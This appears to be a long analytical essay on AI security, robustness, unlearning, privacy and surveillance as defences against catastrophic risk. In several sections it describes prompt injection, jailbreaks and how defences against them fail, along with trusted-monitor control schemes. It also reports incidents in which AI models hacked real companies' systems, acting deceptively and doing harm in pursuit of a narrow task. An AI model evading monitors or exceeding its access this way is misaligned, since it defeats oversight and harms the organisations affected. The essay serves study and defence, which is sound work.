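Work on today's problems can help avoid a later catastrophe only if it carries over to more capable AI or builds capacity, even if it takes nothing away from direct work on catastrophic risk. Security work seems the most likely to carry over. A company that protects its model weights from criminals also makes them harder for a hostile government to steal, and perhaps makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. But a misaligned model would already be inside the system, and security engineers mostly plan for attackers trying to get in from outside.

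### Keeping the weights from being copied

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer can't switch off or recall the copy, so the defence has to work the first time.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues gave developers a scale for measuring how well they protect their model weights. They described five classes of attacker and matched a security level (SL) to each. A company is at a given level if it could probably stop the matching class of attacker.

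| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
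| SL5 | One of the very best state agencies, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report also lists 38 distinct ways to steal model weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee or a burglar in the data centre.

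Most of the recommended defences limit access. A company keeps few copies of the weights, lets few people near them, and has everyone else use the model through an interface from which the weights can't be downloaded. It can also limit how fast data leaves the servers, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and only one megabyte a second can leave the servers, copying them takes 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit works the same way whether a spy, an employee or the model is doing the copying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among the measures that would block a misaligned model.

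But a model has to be connected to something to be useful. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that the RAND team thought current methods were unlikely to secure complex future models that had to interact with the internet.

It is hard to say how far developers have come since then. In a follow-up report in July 2026, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower, easier levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the fifth and highest level into requirements that a data centre could follow. If people were still drafting those requirements in 2026, probably no company had met them.

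The follow-up report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers the know-how that goes into training a good model, which is even harder to guard. It is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give part of it away in a short conversation. A rival who has the know-how and enough computing power doesn't need to steal the weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had access to the documents as an employee.

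The best-known leaks of actual weights also came from people who had permission to hold them. Meta's LLaMA leaked online in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. The French company Mistral confirmed in 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. In 2023 an outside hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and read employees' discussions of their technology but, according to the *New York Times*, didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. None of these cases was a priority operation by a top state agency, and a successful theft by one might never become public.

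Good weight security would prevent a catastrophe that begins with a terrorist group or hostile government stealing the most dangerous model in the world. It would not help with a model that does its damage from the company's own servers, or with one that a developer has released for anyone to download. Even perfect weight security may only delay the day when criminals have an equally good model, because openly released models may catch up, though the delay is valuable if defenders use it. In internal tests in 2025, the AI Security Institute found that openly released models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking ability. The gap was narrower in later tests, but those covered progress only up to February 2026, before some large jumps by closed models, so it may have widened again.

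### Robustness, from altered photographs to hijacked agents

Robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended when given hostile or unusual input. Modern research on it began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier misidentify a photograph. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda so that a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

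Researchers then proposed many defences, and other researchers broke them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They found that seven relied on the same flawed idea, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. The inventors had mostly tested their defences against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence before attacking it.

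Chatbots brought the problem to many more people. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. Prompt injection is difficult to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and the content it is processing as one stream of text.

The same testing mistake also recurred. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks designed for each defence. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

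Some defences have done much better. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a system in which separate models screen Claude's inputs and outputs. It cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then challenged the public to break it, and four people got through all eight levels. A version from January 2026 that uses less computing power refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers spent about 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works for nearly any forbidden question.

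Progress on agents is slower. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a single attempt at prompt injection succeeded about 5% of the time. Attackers succeeded about a third of the time when given ten attempts and 63% of the time when given a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much tougher than others. The results are a real improvement, but a 63% failure rate against persistent attackers is still unacceptable.

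A different approach is to build the agent so that it can't follow instructions in hostile text, whatever they are. People with the security mindset look for this kind of fix. In CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model reads the untrusted material but can't change the plan. In a standard test, the agent completed 77% of the tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent with no protection.

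More robust models would help prevent a catastrophe in which someone uses a company's chatbot to help make a weapon, or takes over agents that run a power grid. Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, and a monitor is useless if the model it watches can manipulate it. Research on resisting hostile input therefore also carries over to supervising misaligned systems, at least until the supervised model becomes much better at manipulation than any human attacker.

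A misaligned model could pass every jailbreak test and still pursue the wrong goal when nobody is trying to trick it. Robustness training also does little once someone steals the weights, because the thief can undo it with further training.

### Repairing the world's software

Once a software flaw is fixed, criminals, spies and runaway AIs can no longer exploit it. Ordinary software repair therefore carries over unusually well to more capable AI, for the same reason that Narayanan and Kapoor's mail filters do.

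AI has sped up the repairs. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in single updates, and that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. According to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne also said that AI can find and exploit old weaknesses, which people have tolerated for too long, on a previously unimaginable scale, though it has not invented new ways to attack.

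So there is a race between people who fix flaws and people who exploit them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin 2026) reported in September that Horne's colleague Dave Chismon expects attackers to gain more from AI. Chismon quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can let an AI agent loose on a network and see what happens. A hospital that did the same to its own network might shut down an operating theatre. Somebody also has to approve the repair, pay for it and take the system offline.

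The early evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders are ahead. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the UK's cyber agency was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and many used cheap open models. Better security for model weights at the leading companies would not have stopped them, but installing the available patches might have.

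More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quoted them as describing "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Some signatories sell the models that are reducing the time left to prepare, and some sell security products, so they had reasons to sound urgent. But the test results that followed in December suggest they were right.

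### The Zero Energy test

No model had finished The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company network with weak defences, until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. The institute had deliberately built the network with a way in. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra later broke into on every attempt.

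The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The institute built the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin gives the median times and costs, and Thesis9 explains why one run doesn't count.

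| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a 12th stopped because of an unrelated fault) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times out of twelve only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%. But the conditions matter a lot. The safeguards were off, so the test doesn't show how the public version would do. The models had to get past only automated security controls, so it also doesn't show whether they could have avoided human defenders. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access.

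The setup error is the most important caveat for anyone designing a network to keep attackers out. It gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no passwords, they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The next version of the test will measure breaking in and moving around separately. The models did show they could move around from inside, which is the more relevant skill for someone worried about an AI that a company runs on its own network.

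The institute also saw both Astra models do original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and making their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. It described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be capable of more than the test required. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

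This makes RAND's scale look out of date after two years. Its weakest attacker is an amateur with up to $1,000, enough for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is unfair in one way, because the amateur starts without a foothold. But the scale assumes that only well-funded attackers can afford much skilled work. A company that reached SL3 against ten human professionals can't assume it is still safe from ten people with a few thousand dollars' worth of AI.

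Real products have held up somewhat better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "elite" category. Oddly, GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the categories don't track difficulty for an AI very well, but the improvement from one model to the next is much clearer.

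OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for instance, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. While it was still assessing GPT-6.2 Astra, the company couldn't rule out this level of ability, so it increased its safeguard testing and security controls. It gave Astra the Critical rating at launch, and the AI Security Institute's results support that rating. OpenAI therefore responded to better hacking by relying more on robustness and security, which have to keep up with the model's abilities.

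Hardening can still be useful. A company can run a capable model against its own network before an attacker does, and at $168 per run, it can afford to repeat this after every major change.

### Cryptography

Most secure connections on the internet depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. If someone finds a fast way to solve one of these problems, the cryptography built on it fails everywhere at once, however carefully companies have configured their systems.

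AI is now finding weaknesses of this sort. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. The other targeted a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws are mathematical and have always been there. The companies reported them to the US government but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) took the announcement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was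 imminent.

The US standards agency, NIST, had already chosen new methods based on different mathematics, because a future quantum computer could break the old ones. The two companies said the new methods don't share the weaknesses. They had planned to switch to them in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had backed the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

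This is a good example of capacity. Cryptographers spent years preparing for quantum computers, and their work turned out to protect against a different danger that few of them had in mind when they began. Without the new standards, the discovery would have left companies with nothing to move to. This doesn't mean that any security project would help in the same way. The new standards helped because they replaced the underlying mathematics instead of patching the old methods against one attack.

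Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people were choosing new ones anyway. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on. The new NIST standards mostly depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by AI, on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack doesn't break the NIST standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised people to move to them.

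Moving to new encryption methods also can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded under the old ones, because they can keep it and read it once they learn how.

The change would help prevent a catastrophe in which an attacker reads military messages, or forges the digital signatures that computers use to check their updates in order to send malicious software to millions of machines at once. It would do little against an AI system that already holds the signing keys because its job is to publish the updates.

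### When the danger is already inside

Companies give their AI agents passwords and let them write code, run experiments and check one another's work. A misaligned agent in that position could use the access it already has instead of breaking in.

Security has something to offer against misalignment because it already deals with insiders. Banks don't let the clerk who requests a large transfer approve it, and Nevo and colleagues put insiders in the third of their five classes of attacker. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research applied the idea to AI in their 2023 paper *AI Control*. They assumed that a strong model might be trying to sabotage its work, so they had a weaker, trusted model check its output and pass the most suspicious cases to people.

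The comparison with a dishonest employee has limits. If two human reviewers each miss 10% of sabotage and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss 1%, but two copies of the same model may miss the same 10%. An auditor can count what a clerk steals, whereas a model that deliberately does safety research slightly badly hasn't broken any rule that a computer could check. Developers may also know less about what a model can do than a bank knows about what a clerk can do.

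Several accidents in 2026 involved failures of both security and alignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a contractor's mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' alignment: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

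A correctly configured sandbox would have prevented all four incidents without any progress on alignment, which is a strong point in favour of ordinary security. But it would not have helped in the AI Security Institute's own incident with Mythos 5, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that the institute had seen deceptive as well as harmful behaviour. People who want agents to do useful work on the internet can't rely on blocking their access to it.

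Anthropic's search for incidents also provides evidence about monitoring. The company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases, but it had missed a set of records, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. It then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The clean-up was impressive, but it took seven months to find a model that wasn't known to be hiding anything, and the reviewer was another version of Claude. OpenAI had a similar problem with timing. Its models hacked several companies in July, including Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent that hack.

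The best outside evidence on how much these safeguards are worth comes from METR. In August Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that "low" was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

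This review was fairly light and was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it asked for no redactions. Anthropic was not very confident about the worst case either. In its list of claims, it calls harm from a hidden flaw that affects everything a model does only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, compared with "likely" for harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

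The reason for a low risk matters because some reasons last longer than others. Let *m* be the chance that a model is badly misaligned, *k* the chance that such a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and *f* the chance that the safeguards then fail to stop it. The risk is *m* × *k* × *f*. If, for illustration, *m* is 10%, *k* is 2% and *f* is 50%, the risk is 0.1%. If models improve until *k* is 100% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%, which is 50 times as high. In practice *f* would probably rise too, since a more capable model is better at getting past safeguards.

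Security work can lower *f*, most likely through sandboxes, limits on copying and trusted monitors, but it has little effect on *m*. Securing a model perfectly against outsiders changes neither *f* nor *m*, and may make it easier to trust the model with more access.

The protection that comes from AI models' limited ability may also be ending. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low too for Anthropic's July models. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

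## Where privacy protection helps and where it gets in the way

Machine unlearning began as a way to obey privacy law. People in the European Union have a right to have their personal data deleted, but a company may already have trained a model on the data, and deleting the original file doesn't remove what the model has memorised. Unlearning changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Researchers have since tried to use it to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. This is the clearest case of a privacy method carrying over to catastrophic risk, although the results have not carried over as well as the aim.

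### What counts as forgetting

The surest way to remove someone's data is to train the model again without it, but this is far too expensive to do after every request. Researchers therefore edit the existing model and try to end up with one that nobody could distinguish from a retrained one. Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the model sees the data, so they have to compare probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition. For any set *R* of possible models,

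Pr[retrained model is in *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[edited model is in *R*] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, editing gives exactly the same range of results as retraining. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier one way than the other.

A model can meet this definition and still contain a lot of information about the subject. Suppose the training data contain many drawings of circles and only a few of stars, and someone asks for two circles and a star to be removed. A model retrained without those three drawings may no longer recognise stars, but it will still recognise circles because many other drawings of them remain in the data. That is enough for privacy, where people only want the effect of their own data removed. It is not much use for keeping information about weapons out of a model, because a model retrained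 without ten papers on a dangerous virus may learn the same facts from the hundreds that remain.

Triantafillou and colleagues call the privacy task "untraining". They want to reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, so that the model resembles one that never saw any example of it. They accept that in practice nobody may be able to list every example. Without a full list, nobody can train the comparison model, which makes success very hard to test.

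*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may also infer the missing knowledge from harmless facts it still has. A model that has lost one recipe for a chemical may retain enough knowledge of chemistry to find another. Barez, Fu and colleagues therefore consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning. Even for privacy, tests can only show that deletion is probable, while the law treats data as either deleted or not.

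### Removing knowledge that could help make weapons

Researchers have four main ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model:

- Gradient ascent: training normally adjusts a model to predict text better. Researchers reverse the adjustment on dangerous text, which tends to damage the model's general ability too.
- Steering: they change what the model computes internally when it reads about a dangerous topic, so that it can't use what it knows.
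- Filtering: they leave the dangerous documents out of the training data. Strictly speaking, this is prevention and not unlearning.
- Suppression during training: they filter the data, and also use some of the removed documents to push the model away from the topic while it is still learning everything else.

The work on weapons grew quickly after *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, originally had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The current version has about 3,700 questions, based on the counts in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). They cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so that publishing them wouldn't help an attacker much.

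Li and colleagues also introduced a steering method. They told a model either that it was a novice in a subject or that it was an expert, and compared its internal activity in the two cases. They then trained the model to minimise *F* + α*K*, where *F* measures how far its activity on dangerous text is from a novice's, *K* measures how much its activity on ordinary text has changed, and α sets the balance between the two.

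The method brought two models' scores close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. An automated attack extracted answers from an original model in under 50 steps but only gibberish from the edited one after 2,500, though the researchers tried this on just one question from each of two subjects. The edited model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and network defenders need. Li and colleagues suggested giving the full model to approved users, such as virologists, and the edited one to everyone else.

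These results now look weaker. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so part of a high score may reflect skill at taking tests. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested RMU, a successor to the 2024 method, on several models and showed that a method can work on one model and have no effect on another.

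| Model and test | Dangerous biology, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues | 65.5% → 29.3% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, Li and colleagues | 76.3% → 30.9% | 72.9% → 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* | 69.8% → 32.9% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* | 81.5% → 83.0% | 80.8% → 81.8% |

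Size alone can't explain the failure on Qwen, because the earlier method worked on a slightly larger model. Researchers may need to adjust the settings for each model, which would make it hard for a regulator to require one standard procedure. Another method in the same tests reduced Llama's biology score to the level of guessing, but it did the same to the model's general knowledge score.

### How long the removal lasts

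A model that scores low just after unlearning may still contain the knowledge but no longer show it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that clever prompts or a little further training, even on something harmless, can bring the knowledge back. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing methods also fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight. People routinely compress models to run them on cheaper computers, so a user could undo the protection without meaning to.

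Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection than the older methods. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. A program searched each document for terms linked to biological threats, and in one version a small AI model then decided which flagged documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what models protected by the older methods could withstand.

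But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, such as through a web search. Adding a steering method prevented this. No combination of defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried could withstand an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. They note that an attacker with a search tool could often just read the results without the model's help. This is less reassuring if the model is capable, because it may be able to explain what the attacker doesn't understand.

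Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested suppression during training, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to restore the model to the level of an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone, 150,000 after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million after suppression. Suppression raised the amount needed to 3 times that of filtering in the smallest model and 20 times in the largest, with little harm to general ability.

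This is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in training, or very roughly fifteen novels. An attacker could easily train on that much text. Filtering failed much sooner here than in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two tests aren't comparable. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text in general, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could answer questions about a narrow set of threats. Nobody knows yet whether the advantage of suppression would keep growing in models hundreds of times larger.

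Removing information from a model also has a theoretical limit as a safeguard. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives examples in which a model contains no information about some data yet recovers the related ability in a single training step. Tamper resistance depends on how quickly the model would relearn the material, which depends on the rest of its weights as well.

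Unlearning is therefore more useful for a model that stays on the company's servers, where outsiders can't freely retrain it. There it backs up the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because someone who gets past the refusals still won't find the knowledge. For a model that anyone can download, unlearning mostly delays people who want to restore the knowledge.

Deleting knowledge from a model is less useful against loss of control. Barez and colleagues suggest removing what a model knows about its own situation, such as how its developers train and test it, since a misaligned model could use that knowledge to behave well only when someone is watching. But a much smarter model might infer the same facts from its surroundings. They also doubt that deleting knowledge can reliably correct a model's values, because those values arise from everything it has learned.

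### Why differential privacy protects people and not secrets

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a model can learn from any one record in the first place. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record, and *M* the training procedure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *R* of possible results,

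Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *R*] + δ.

The formula that defines differential privacy is nearly the same as the one for unlearning, which researchers modelled on it. Developers usually satisfy it by limiting how much each record can change the model's weights at every training step and then adding random noise.

Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 0, and a model trained without your medical record would have a one in a million chance of revealing your diagnosis by a lucky guess. Including your record can raise that chance to at most e in a million, or about 2.7 in a million, so you risk very little by letting the company use it.

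The guarantee gets weaker when several records contain the same fact. Removing each record can change the probability by a factor of up to e, so removing ten can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, which is the same as having ε = 10. The one-in-a-million chance could then become 2.2%. With 14 records, the factor is about 1.2 million, so the guarantee no longer limits that chance.

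That is an upper bound, so the real leak could be much smaller. But companies want their models to learn what many documents repeat, because that is most of what makes a model useful. Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is usually spread over textbooks, papers and forums, so differential privacy does almost nothing to keep it out. A developer could treat all the documents about a weapon as a single record, but would have to find them first, and could then leave them out of the training data.

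Data poisoning runs into the same arithmetic. Differential privacy limits the damage from one planted document, but an attacker can plant hundreds.

### Checking a rival's training without seeing it

Privacy technology may do more against catastrophic risk by helping rivals to trust each other. Suppose two countries agree not to train AI systems on data about biological weapons. Each will want to check that the other is complying, but neither will hand over its weights or its data. A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Applied to training, it would work roughly like this:

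1. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from the data and the weights. Nobody can work backwards from it, but the developer can't later swap in different data or weights without failing the check.
2. The developer's computers produce a proof that the agreed training procedure, run on the committed data, leads to the committed weights.
3. The rival checks the proof with its own software and never sees the data or the weights.

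*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also describes other kinds of proof. A company can prove that an answer came from a particular model, or that it capped each record's influence and added the noise it promised. It can also prove how well a model scores on inputs that an auditor chooses, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on how long the training took.

The main obstacle to proving a whole training run is the amount of computation it takes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) found the method feasible for useful but limited models, but concluded that without major optimisation even the most efficient general-purpose systems can't handle a full training run. The proof also reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

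Checking a random sample of steps takes less work. If a developer cheats in 1% of the steps, an inspector who checks 300 steps has a 95% chance of finding at least one where the developer cheated (1 − 0.99^300). But if the developer needs to cheat in only one step out of a million, the same inspection would almost certainly miss it.

Secure hardware may be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips with a protected area that computes a code from a model's weights and software, which would show whether a company is deploying the same model that inspectors tested. In June 2025 it estimated that this method was one to four years away, and it was unclear whether existing chips could be made secure enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers related proposals, including enclosures that reveal tampering and monitors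 on network cables.

None of this would reveal a secret data centre, and a proof that a developer followed the agreed procedure doesn't show that the resulting model is safe. But rivals have more reason to join a pause or a limit on training if inspection doesn't expose their secrets.

### Watching users, and watching everyone

An AI company will find it much harder to catch a user who is planning a mass killing if it can't read what the user writes. It may have to scan conversations as they happen. If the user asks for one piece of a plan in March and another in June, the company also has to keep the earlier conversation. If the user has five accounts, it has to know that they belong to the same person. Someone who rents computing power to train a dangerous model doesn't need a chatbot, so the firms that rent out chips would have to identify their customers, much as banks do. Each of these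 steps makes misuse easier to detect but also takes privacy away from people who have done nothing wrong.

Most of the people such a system flags will be innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning a mass killing. A scanner that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 planners and about a million innocent people. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent people, they would still report about 10,000 of them to the police, after reading the private conversations of about a million.

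In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery.

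Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

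Bostrom thinks states would need extremely effective policing, backed by real-time surveillance of everyone, for a general defence against black balls that individuals could use. In one example from the paper, every citizen wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer.

The surveillance would have to be nearly perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, and a system that stopped 99% of them would still miss 80.

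Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that the world should build such a system, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance. The student newspaper Cherwell quotes him saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper also lists dangers of surveillance, which could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If the wrong people captured a world government, they might never allow experiments that could reveal a better alternative.

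This last danger is itself an existential risk, even if it kills nobody. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warned that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could help bring this about. His figure is a guess, but if global surveillance raised the chance from 5% to 10%, it would have to lower the chance of other, equally permanent disasters by more than five percentage points to be worth having. A system that relied on AI to watch everyone would also be very useful to an out-of-control AI that took it over.

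Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that their number isn't fixed and that totalitarianism radicalises some of its victims. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Still, Bostrom's argument depends heavily on how many such people there are, so even a small increase would matter.

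Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance to find those that could devastate civilization before anyone invents them. This would intrude much less on ordinary people, but the map would also help anyone looking for such a technology.

### The dispute over Tumbler Ridge

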